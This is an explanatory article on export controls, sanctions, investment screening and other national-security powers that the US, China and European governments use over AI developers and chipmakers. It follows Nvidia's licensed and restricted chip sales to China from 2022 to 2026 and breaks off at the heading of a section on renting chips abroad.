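# Export controls and national-security powers over AI companies in the West and China

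## The legal powers governments use over AI companies

Export controls and related national-security laws let a government restrict what a company buys, whom it sells to and who owns it, and sometimes let the government order the company to work for the state. Legislators wrote most of these laws with weapons, wartime industry or foreign takeovers in mind. Since 2022 the United States, China and several European governments have used them on companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and on their chip suppliers.

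Governments can easily reach AI developers with these powers. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised processors, which are designed by a handful of firms and mostly made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC. Developers provide the finished models over the internet to customers in dozens of countries, and they raise the money to build them from investors around the world.

The powers differ in what they take from a company. An export control deprives foreign buyers of supplies and domestic sellers of customers. Financial sanctions do the same and also freeze the target's money. Investment review can limit who owns or funds a company. A ban on government purchases takes away the state as a customer. Laws such as the US Defense Production Act can take away a company's freedom to refuse the state's orders.

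### How a US export control works

An export control is a legal rule against sending goods, software or technology to certain places, people or uses without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian and "dual-use" technology (technology with both civilian and military uses). BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and sets out its rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

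An exporter first asks whether the item falls under US jurisdiction. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value, or more than 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations. For some sensitive items, any amount is enough. Published information and software are excluded, which is the main reason open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have remained outside the regulations.

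BIS classifies controlled items on its Commerce Control List, giving each a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Items under US jurisdiction that are not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's classification code, the destination, the buyer and the use. The same chip may need a licence for China but not for France. The buyer alone can be enough to trigger the requirement. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a licence even for an office chair if the seller knows that it is going to the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

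If the sale does need a licence, the outcome depends on BIS's licensing policy. BIS may presume approval, weigh each case, or apply a presumption of denial, under which it refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason. BIS can open or close a market by changing this policy, without changing the list of controlled items. For example, in January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

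### Reach abroad, and reach over named firms

Factories outside the United States make most advanced chips, so a control limited to American goods would miss them. To address this, BIS uses the foreign direct product rule, which places a foreign-made good under US jurisdiction if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. BIS counts testing machines as essential equipment. Since the leading chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea run on American tools, a processor that contains no American parts and never enters the United States can still need a US licence. The rule has several versions, each of which combines a test of the product with a test of its destination or recipient.

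The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive items under US jurisdiction without a licence. The legal test, as BIS states it, is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides which organisations to list. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely.

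Listed companies can trade through subsidiaries, and in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least 50 per cent owned by listed entities. It suspended this change within weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". A chip designer in California who shows controlled design files to an Indian colleague has exported them to India, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. BIS's *Export*, the section that defines the term, applies this to technology and to source code, the form of a program that people read and write, but not to object code, the form that machines run. BIS's *Release* defines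 a release as an inspection that reveals the technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it.

These definitions predate commercial chatbots and fit them badly. Users of a hosted AI model see its answers but not its weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order against the AI developer Anthropic, therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such use as a release. It notes that BIS had long classed cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The government's best reply is that someone who collects enough answers can train another model on them and so copy part of the original's ability, a technique called distillation. But a patient engineer can also reconstruct source code from object code, and BIS still excludes object code from the deemed-export rule.

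### The "is informed" letter

In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item, use or customer. Unlike the instruments described so far, the letter has no public text that a company can look up. According to the law firm Venable (2024), it sets out which items or activities need a licence and which review policy applies, and a company that goes ahead without the licence breaks the EAR. Wilful violations carry up to twenty years in prison.

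Several sections of the regulations let BIS send such letters, each to address a stated danger. The military-intelligence section, for example, lets BIS write to a company when it sees "an unacceptable risk" of use by or diversion to the military intelligence services of China, Russia and a few other countries. Applications under that section face a presumption of denial, so the letter is close to a ban. For foreign-made goods, officials may give the notice orally if they follow it with a written version within two working days.

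BIS has often used letters as an interim step before a general rule. It wrote to chip companies in 2022 before publishing that October's chip controls (Export Compliance Daily, 2023), and a lawyer quoted there saw the agency doing "more and more of this" to get ahead of its own rulemaking on new technologies. The section on *"Is-informed" notices* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, also gives BIS the same power over carmakers and importers of parts for connected vehicles. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic went further than an interim step. It required a licence before any foreign person could use the company's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

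### How export controls reached AI

BIS first regulated AI by controlling hardware. On 7 October 2022 it imposed controls on advanced chips, computers that contain them and the machines that make them, with the aim of restricting China's access. BIS (2023) restated the reason, which was that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. The October 2023 revision changed the performance thresholds and extended the controls to more countries. It set a presumption of denial for chip exports to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It applied the same presumption to companies headquartered in any of these places, wherever the chips were going. Neither rule controlled the AI models themselves.

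The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration released on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every country. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips under an exception. Licence applications for arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. All other countries could expect approval up to a national ceiling for 2025 to 2027, which a country could double by giving assurances to the US government.

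The rule also created ECCN 4E091, the first US export control on the weights of AI models. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 computational operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, so more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved. King & Spalding knew of no open model above the threshold at the time.

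BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover models trained abroad. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), BIS treated the chips and servers in a data centre as "major components" of a plant, and the weights as the plant's product. A company in Paris that trained a large closed model on controlled chips would have needed an American licence to send its own weights to another country, unless an exception applied.

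The rule was never enforced. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. But a press release cannot repeal a regulation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and its text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Pillsbury, another law firm, warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, and that those who had relied on the press release were taking some risk. Most accounts, including the Harvard Law Review essay, nonetheless date the end of the rule to the day of the announcement.

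BIS formally repealed 4E091, the control designed for model weights, only with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when the government wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but the government used a different control.

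### Sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most US financial sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president may freeze property and forbid transactions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the sanctions. A full OFAC listing hurts a company more than being put on the Entity List, because banks around the world stop dealing with the company.

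IEEPA reaches services more easily than export law does, and OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, according to Harvard Law Review. But the Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate trade in "informational materials", a category Congress wrote with books, films and news in mind. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's orders against TikTok. Whether an AI model's output counts as informational material is unsettled. ECRA has no such exemption, though the EAR excludes published information.

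### Owners, capital and the state as customer

Foreign investors in an American company may need clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments chaired by the Treasury. CFIUS can examine a takeover, or a minority stake in a sensitive technology firm, before or after the deal closes. It has 45 days to review a deal and usually 45 more to investigate it, after which the president has 15 days to block the deal or order a sale. In practice, most companies negotiate conditions or withdraw.

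Since January 2025 the Treasury has also restricted outbound investment. It bars Americans from some investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and requires them to report others. As BIS did, the Treasury sets its AI limits partly by training compute, but its threshold is lower. It bans investment in developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

The government can also stop buying from a company by designating it a supply-chain risk, which means finding that its product endangers government systems. The designation bars the company from some or all government work. One statute lets the defence secretary exclude a company from contracts for military and intelligence systems. Another, from 2018, also covers the civilian government and normally gives the company notice and time to respond. Congress wrote both with foreign sabotage in mind, and the familiar examples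 were the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei and the Russian software firm Kaspersky.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence, under threat of fines or prison, and protects them from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. The Act also lets the government demand information. In October 2023, the Biden administration issued an order that used this power to make AI developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The DPA clearly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' when a company already sells the product. It is much less clear that the government can change a company's terms of sale or demand a product the company has declined to make.

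### The Chinese counterparts

China built its present export control system quickly and modelled it partly on the American one. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, allows the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) to list controlled items, license their export and keep a list of barred foreign buyers. MOFCOM may also temporarily control an unlisted item for up to two years. The law expressly allows countermeasures against countries that abuse export controls in ways that harm China.

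MOFCOM has used these powers against both countries and firms. In April 2025 it put 16 American entities on its export control list and banned exports of dual-use items to them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). A separate, broader "unreliable entity list" bars the 11 American entities added that month from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). A third measure bars in principle any sale to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chipmaking and defence.

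All three are now on hold. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), MOFCOM has suspended the two lists for these entities until about 10 January 2027, when the American pause on the 50 per cent ownership rule also ends, and the metals ban until 27 January. Each government keeps its measures in reserve and renews the truce a few months at a time.

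An older instrument, China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, bears more directly on Chinese AI companies. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing for a sale of TikTok, the government added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say in any deal. In October 2026 MOFCOM proposed controls on a longer list of AI technologies. The state planning commission and MOFCOM also jointly run a security review of foreign purchases of Chinese companies, in force since January 2021. Under the exit and entry law of 2012, the authorities can stop a citizen, including an AI founder or engineer, from leaving the country if they judge that the departure may endanger national security. American export law has no equivalent, since it allows BIS to forbid an engineer to share a design abroad but not to leave the country.

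### Europe and Britain

A 2021 European Union regulation lists the dual-use goods that need an export licence, and national authorities decide the applications. They can also tell an individual exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because they suspect a military or weapons use, much as BIS does by letter. Member states may add their own controls, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for advanced chipmaking machines, for which the Dutch company ASML is the key supplier. The EU has no rule as broad as the US foreign direct product rule, so its controls mostly apply to goods leaving its own territory.

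Investment screening is also mainly national. Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 is among the stronger screening laws. It requires buyers to notify the government of many acquisitions in sensitive sectors, including AI, and lets ministers call in other deals for review up to five years after completion.

Powers to direct a running company are rarer, and governments have tended to rely on old statutes or pass new ones quickly. The Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to intervene at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. In April of that year, the British Parliament passed a law in a single Saturday to give ministers control over the steelworks at Scunthorpe.

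### Speed, publicity and the courts

A company's ability to influence or challenge the use of these powers depends on the procedures the government must follow. The benchmark in the United States is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires most agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments and defend the final rule in court.

| Power | Published rule first? | Speed against one company | Court review |
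|---|---|---|---|
| US export control rule | Yes, but no advance comment needed | On publication | None under the APA |
| "Is informed" letter | No | Same day | None under the APA |
| Entity List | Published entry, no warning needed | On publication | None under the APA |
| IEEPA sanctions | Emergency order | Same day | Yes, with much deference |
| CFIUS | No | Usually weeks to months | Of the procedure, not of the president's decision |
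| Defence procurement exclusion | No | No fixed minimum | Limited |
| DPA order | No | Days, or hours in an emergency | Yes, but narrow |
| Chinese export licence refusal | Control list or notice | No fixed minimum | None; the ministry's own reconsideration is final |
| Chinese investment review | No | Weeks to months | None; the decision is final |
| British investment review | No | Weeks to months | Yes, on a short deadline |

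The entries for export controls come from one sentence of ECRA, in section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which exempts nearly everything done under the act from the APA's chapters on rulemaking and judicial review. The Export Administration Act of 1979 already had a version of this exemption, which the National Academies Press volume on that law describes as unique among the major export control statutes of its day. BIS defends the exemption on grounds of speed. When companies complained that they had no time to prepare for the October 2022 rule, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on the equipment it wanted to deny them. This is a good argument for rules aimed at buyers who could stockpile, but a weaker one for measures against an American company that is in no position to do so.

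Congress kept some checks for itself, but they apply to general rules. The president must notify two committees before amending the EAR, but a letter to one company does not amend them. Agencies must also report new rules to Congress, which can then vote them down, but the law exempts rules "of particular applicability", which GAO reads as those addressed to an identified entity and its particular circumstances. An "is informed" letter seems to fit that description clearly. The recipient can still apply for the licence or bargain. It can also go to court, but only to claim that the government violated the Constitution or used a power Congress never gave it.

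## Nvidia's chip sales to China, 2022 to 2026

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the processors developers use to train large AI models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Between August 2022 and January 2026, the US government changed the terms of Nvidia's sales to China six times, tightening them at first and loosening them from the summer of 2025. The Chinese government began to restrict the same chips just as the US was allowing their sale. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping the most powerful chip it had permission to sell in China.

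### Chips designed to fit the rules

In its first restriction, on 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send China its two best data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100, or anything as powerful. The rule published in October 2022 covered any chip with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a connection to neighbouring chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

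The export controls covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could sell China chips that failed one. It sold the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip connection slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s, and later the H800, an H100 with the connection slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both calculated as fast as the originals in the number formats used for AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

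In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied on processing alone. It measures this by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length (number of binary digits) of the numbers it works on. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so a raw count of operations would depend on the format the maker chose to advertise. Multiplying by bit length mostly cancels out this difference.

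Nvidia's H20, the chip it designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. On 8-bit numbers it performs 296 trillion, which gives the same TPP (296 × 8 = 2,368). The H200, which Nvidia designed for the rest of the world, performs about 989 trillion at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

The 2023 rule controlled every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from combining smaller chips to get the same computing power, it also controlled some weaker chips based on their "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 needed a licence if its density was 1.6 or more, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 3.2 or more. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of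 about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9. Its TPP was 32 points below the first limit, and its density was about 0.3 below the second. Such narrow margins strongly suggest that Nvidia designed the chip to stay under both limits.

The January 2026 rule set much higher limits for case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip needed a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads its memory, below 6,500 GB/s.

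| Chip | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below the 2023 thresholds? | Below the 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 | No | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

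The H200 scores more than three times the main 2023 threshold but only three quarters of the 2026 limit. The 2026 limit is just above the score of the MI325X, made by Nvidia's smaller American rival AMD, and well below that of the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. BIS seems to have chosen the products before it set the numbers.

TPP is a reasonable guide to how fast a chip can train a model but a poor guide to how fast it can run one, because the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each token it generates. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H200's TPP but reads its memory faster than the H100, so it suited Chinese companies that wanted to serve chatbots to millions of users. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion, or 13 per cent of its total revenue.

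### The H20 stopped, then released for a share of revenue

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. The H20 was below every threshold BIS had published, but officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later they said the requirement would last indefinitely.

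Nvidia had built up a large stock of the H20, a chip it designed for China, and took a charge of $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. AMD faced the same requirement for its China chip, the MI308, and took a charge of about $800 million.

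The government reversed itself in three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The government issued the licences in August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales in return. President Trump said that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down.

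Charging for an export licence raises two legal problems. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state, and the Supreme Court has read the clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge rose with the value of the cargo and so did not qualify as a fee for a service. A charge of 15 per cent of revenue also rises with the value of the goods sold. The second problem is that ECRA prohibits any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application.

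The government could argue that the money was neither a tax nor a fee because the companies had agreed to pay it. But they agreed in order to get licences that the government could otherwise refuse. A stronger argument against the constitutional claim is that a chip sent from Taiwan to China never leaves an American state. That argument does not answer the claim under ECRA, whose ban on fees is not limited to goods leaving a state.

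Critics also argued on policy grounds that a licence is supposed to depend on whether the sale endangers national security, and that a payment to the Treasury does not reduce that danger.

No court ruled on any of this, and the obvious plaintiffs, Nvidia and AMD, preferred the licences to a lawsuit. Nvidia told investors that officials expected the government to receive 15 per cent or more of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but had published no regulation requiring it. By November 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million in revenue from H20s under the new licences, and a 15 per cent share would have been $7.5 million.

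### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. He wrote in a post quoted by ArcaMax that 25 per cent "will be paid to the United States of America". This was a much larger concession than the one made in the summer, because the H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance of the H20.

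BIS put the decision into law on 15 January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. It limited the change to chips already on sale in the United States. According to the text in the Federal Register (2026), an application qualifies only if the exporter certifies, with supporting evidence, that it meets these conditions:

- The exporter's total shipments of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, do not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States since the chip went on sale.
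- The sale does not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal checks every shipment on American soil, by testing a sample, to confirm that the chips match the application.
- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and no military user or company on the Entity List takes part in the deal or gets remote access.
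- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter gives BIS a description of the screening and of the site's physical security.
- The exporter names every intended remote user located or headquartered in China, Russia or six other listed places.
- A buyer that rents out computing time does not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to users missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees.

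BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year. It also kept a way to stop the sales without issuing another rule. It may disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", including by a letter to a single exporter. That exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, as do shipments directly from Taiwan to China. H200s made in Taiwan must therefore be shipped to the United States before they can be exported to China under the policy.

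Routing the chips through the United States made it possible to collect the 25 per cent. The rule itself sets no fee. Instead, the president used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him tax imports on national-security grounds, to put a 25 per cent tariff on these chips as they enter the country. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, by Tang and Tran (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the tariff as the purpose of the routing.

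The tariff is easier to defend in court than the revenue share, because Congress has let the president tax imports and the Constitution does not forbid it. But a court that looked at the tariff's substance could still call it a tax on exports, which the Constitution does forbid. The president exempted chips for American data centres, so the duty falls mainly on chips that enter the country only to be re-exported. The government can also no longer argue that the chips never leave an American state, since its own rule requires them to.

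Congress reacted quickly but did not stop the sales. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), the bill would require the administration to notify Congress before chips at least as capable as the H20 went to adversaries, much as it does for arms sales. Fifteen other Republicans co-sponsored the bill. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it, endorsing a post saying it would handicap the president in dealing with China.

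### Beijing's limits on the same trade

The Chinese government had started to discourage purchases before Nvidia shipped the first licensed H20. On 31 July 2025 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20 that could let someone track the chips or switch them off. Nvidia denied that there were any. The regulator correctly noted that members of the US Congress wanted to require location tracking in exported chips.

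In August, according to press reports, officials asked Chinese technology companies to justify their H20 orders and urged them to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September the regulator reportedly told the largest companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. In both cases the Chinese government relied on private instructions that companies could not safely ignore, rather than a published ban. This left Nvidia with no published rule to challenge and let officials make exceptions whenever they wanted.

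Chinese companies soon wanted to buy the H200, which was much better than anything Chinese factories could supply in quantity, and the government started to ration it. Tang and Tran cite reports that officials approved some imports only if the buyer also bought enough Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio, and warned companies against foreign chips unless they were strictly necessary. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) summarises a report in The Information that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers for training models. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips. For inference, which means running finished models, the government wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first.

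Meanwhile, US approvals far outpaced deliveries. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Yet *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible in mid-July.

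The first chips imported under China's case-by-case licences arrived in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company had to keep most of the chips the US allowed it to buy, understood to be up to 100,000, outside the mainland. This was hard to reconcile with the January US rule, which offers case-by-case review only for users inside China and Macau. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong satisfies both governments, because US export law treats it as part of China while Chinese customs treats it as separate territory.

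In early November, two people familiar with the matter said about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, AsiaOne reported. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months, and small quantities had entered mainland China by indirect routes. The Chinese ministries responsible for industry and economic planning did not comment.

### Licences, shipments and revenue in late 2026

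BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish those for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips for China and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and lists four of the buyers: Tencent with 150,000 chips, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000.

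All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as Mast's committee pointed out. This seems to conflict with the condition against military use, but the list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing. BIS has a separate definition of a military end user, and companies on the Pentagon's list do not automatically meet it. The documents also include Nvidia's requests to sell through what the committee calls possible smuggling fronts.

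Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule's 50 per cent cap would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s. If most of the 879,000 approved chips were H200s, the United States had licensed nearly that many within five months of publishing the rule.

Nvidia earned far less than these figures imply. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She added that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" them and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

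The $2.4 billion is about half of what Nvidia had earned from the weaker H20 in the quarter when the government stopped its sale. It also casts some doubt on the reported Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 H200s. At about $27,000 each, the price reported when sales opened, that many chips would cost about $16 billion, while $2.4 billion buys roughly 90,000. Sales in earlier quarters cannot easily explain the difference if deliveries were still negligible in July. Either Nvidia had shipped many chips without yet recording a sale, or the two anonymous sources overstated the number.

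Even a smaller stockpile would be a good reason to stop sending more. Other things had also changed that month. Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 decision, had resigned the week before, and on 16 November the Commerce Department had issued its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security, export controls and trade risk on the day of Kress's announcement, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics" were "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

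Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. In October, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. Nvidia's largest Chinese orders were again for a chip weak enough to comply with the export rules, as the A800 had been four years earlier. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, wrote that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards.

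### The argument over selling

Huang defended the sales as a way to keep the Chinese market. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. On this view, as long as Chinese engineers can buy Nvidia chips, they will keep using American tools, and Chinese rivals such as Huawei will lack the customers they need to improve. The revenue also pays for the research that keeps Nvidia ahead.

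Opponents argue that selling China chips relieves its worst shortage. China has plenty of engineers and electricity, but it cannot make enough advanced chips, because export controls also deny its factories the best machines. Mast said at a hearing in January that if Nvidia sold freely, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that the expert witnesses there did not think China was about to take the lead, but they too warned that more American chips could speed up its AI and military programmes.

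The evidence for a shortage is good. The estimated quota of just under a million H200s was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. High prices also suggest that buyers had no good substitute. One of AsiaOne's sources said that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

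The claim about dependence is weaker, because it holds only if Beijing cooperates. If Beijing admits American chips for training but reserves inference for Chinese ones, it eases its shortage and still gives its own chipmakers a large protected market. Tang and Tran conclude that H200 imports may serve as "a temporary bridge" while Chinese production grows. Some dependence would remain, since engineers experiment most in training, and changing software is most disruptive there. But Washington stopped H20 sales overnight, and Chinese buyers who saw that happen will want a second supplier, however good Nvidia's software is.

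American research also does not seem to need the money from Chinese sales. Nvidia's revenue passed $200 billion in the year to January 2026, with almost nothing from licensed sales to China. While customers elsewhere buy everything Nvidia can produce, a lost Chinese order costs it little, because the same factory capacity can make chips for someone else. The argument that Chinese sales fund American research would be stronger if demand elsewhere fell. The January rule in effect allows for that, since it permits sales to China only if they don't reduce the supply to American buyers.

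Some Chinese companies would rent or smuggle chips if they could not buy a licensed H200, but opponents of the sales tend to compare a licensed H200 with no chip at all. When a sale is licensed, BIS at least learns who the buyer is and where the chip is supposed to be. The value of that information depends on whether anyone can check it. Tang and Tran think checking would be very hard, because buyers can move chips after import and shell companies can hide the real user. Nvidia has developed software that reports which country a chip is in, but it appears to work only on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

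## Chinese firms renting chips abroad, Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them abroad. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, would buy the chips, and a developer in Beijing would send its training data there over the internet, train a model for several weeks and download it. The rental needed no American licence because the chips stayed in Malaysia. The US government left this route open for four years after it first restricted chip sales to China, and closed most of it on 19 November 2026.

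### Renting chips, and owning them through subsidiaries

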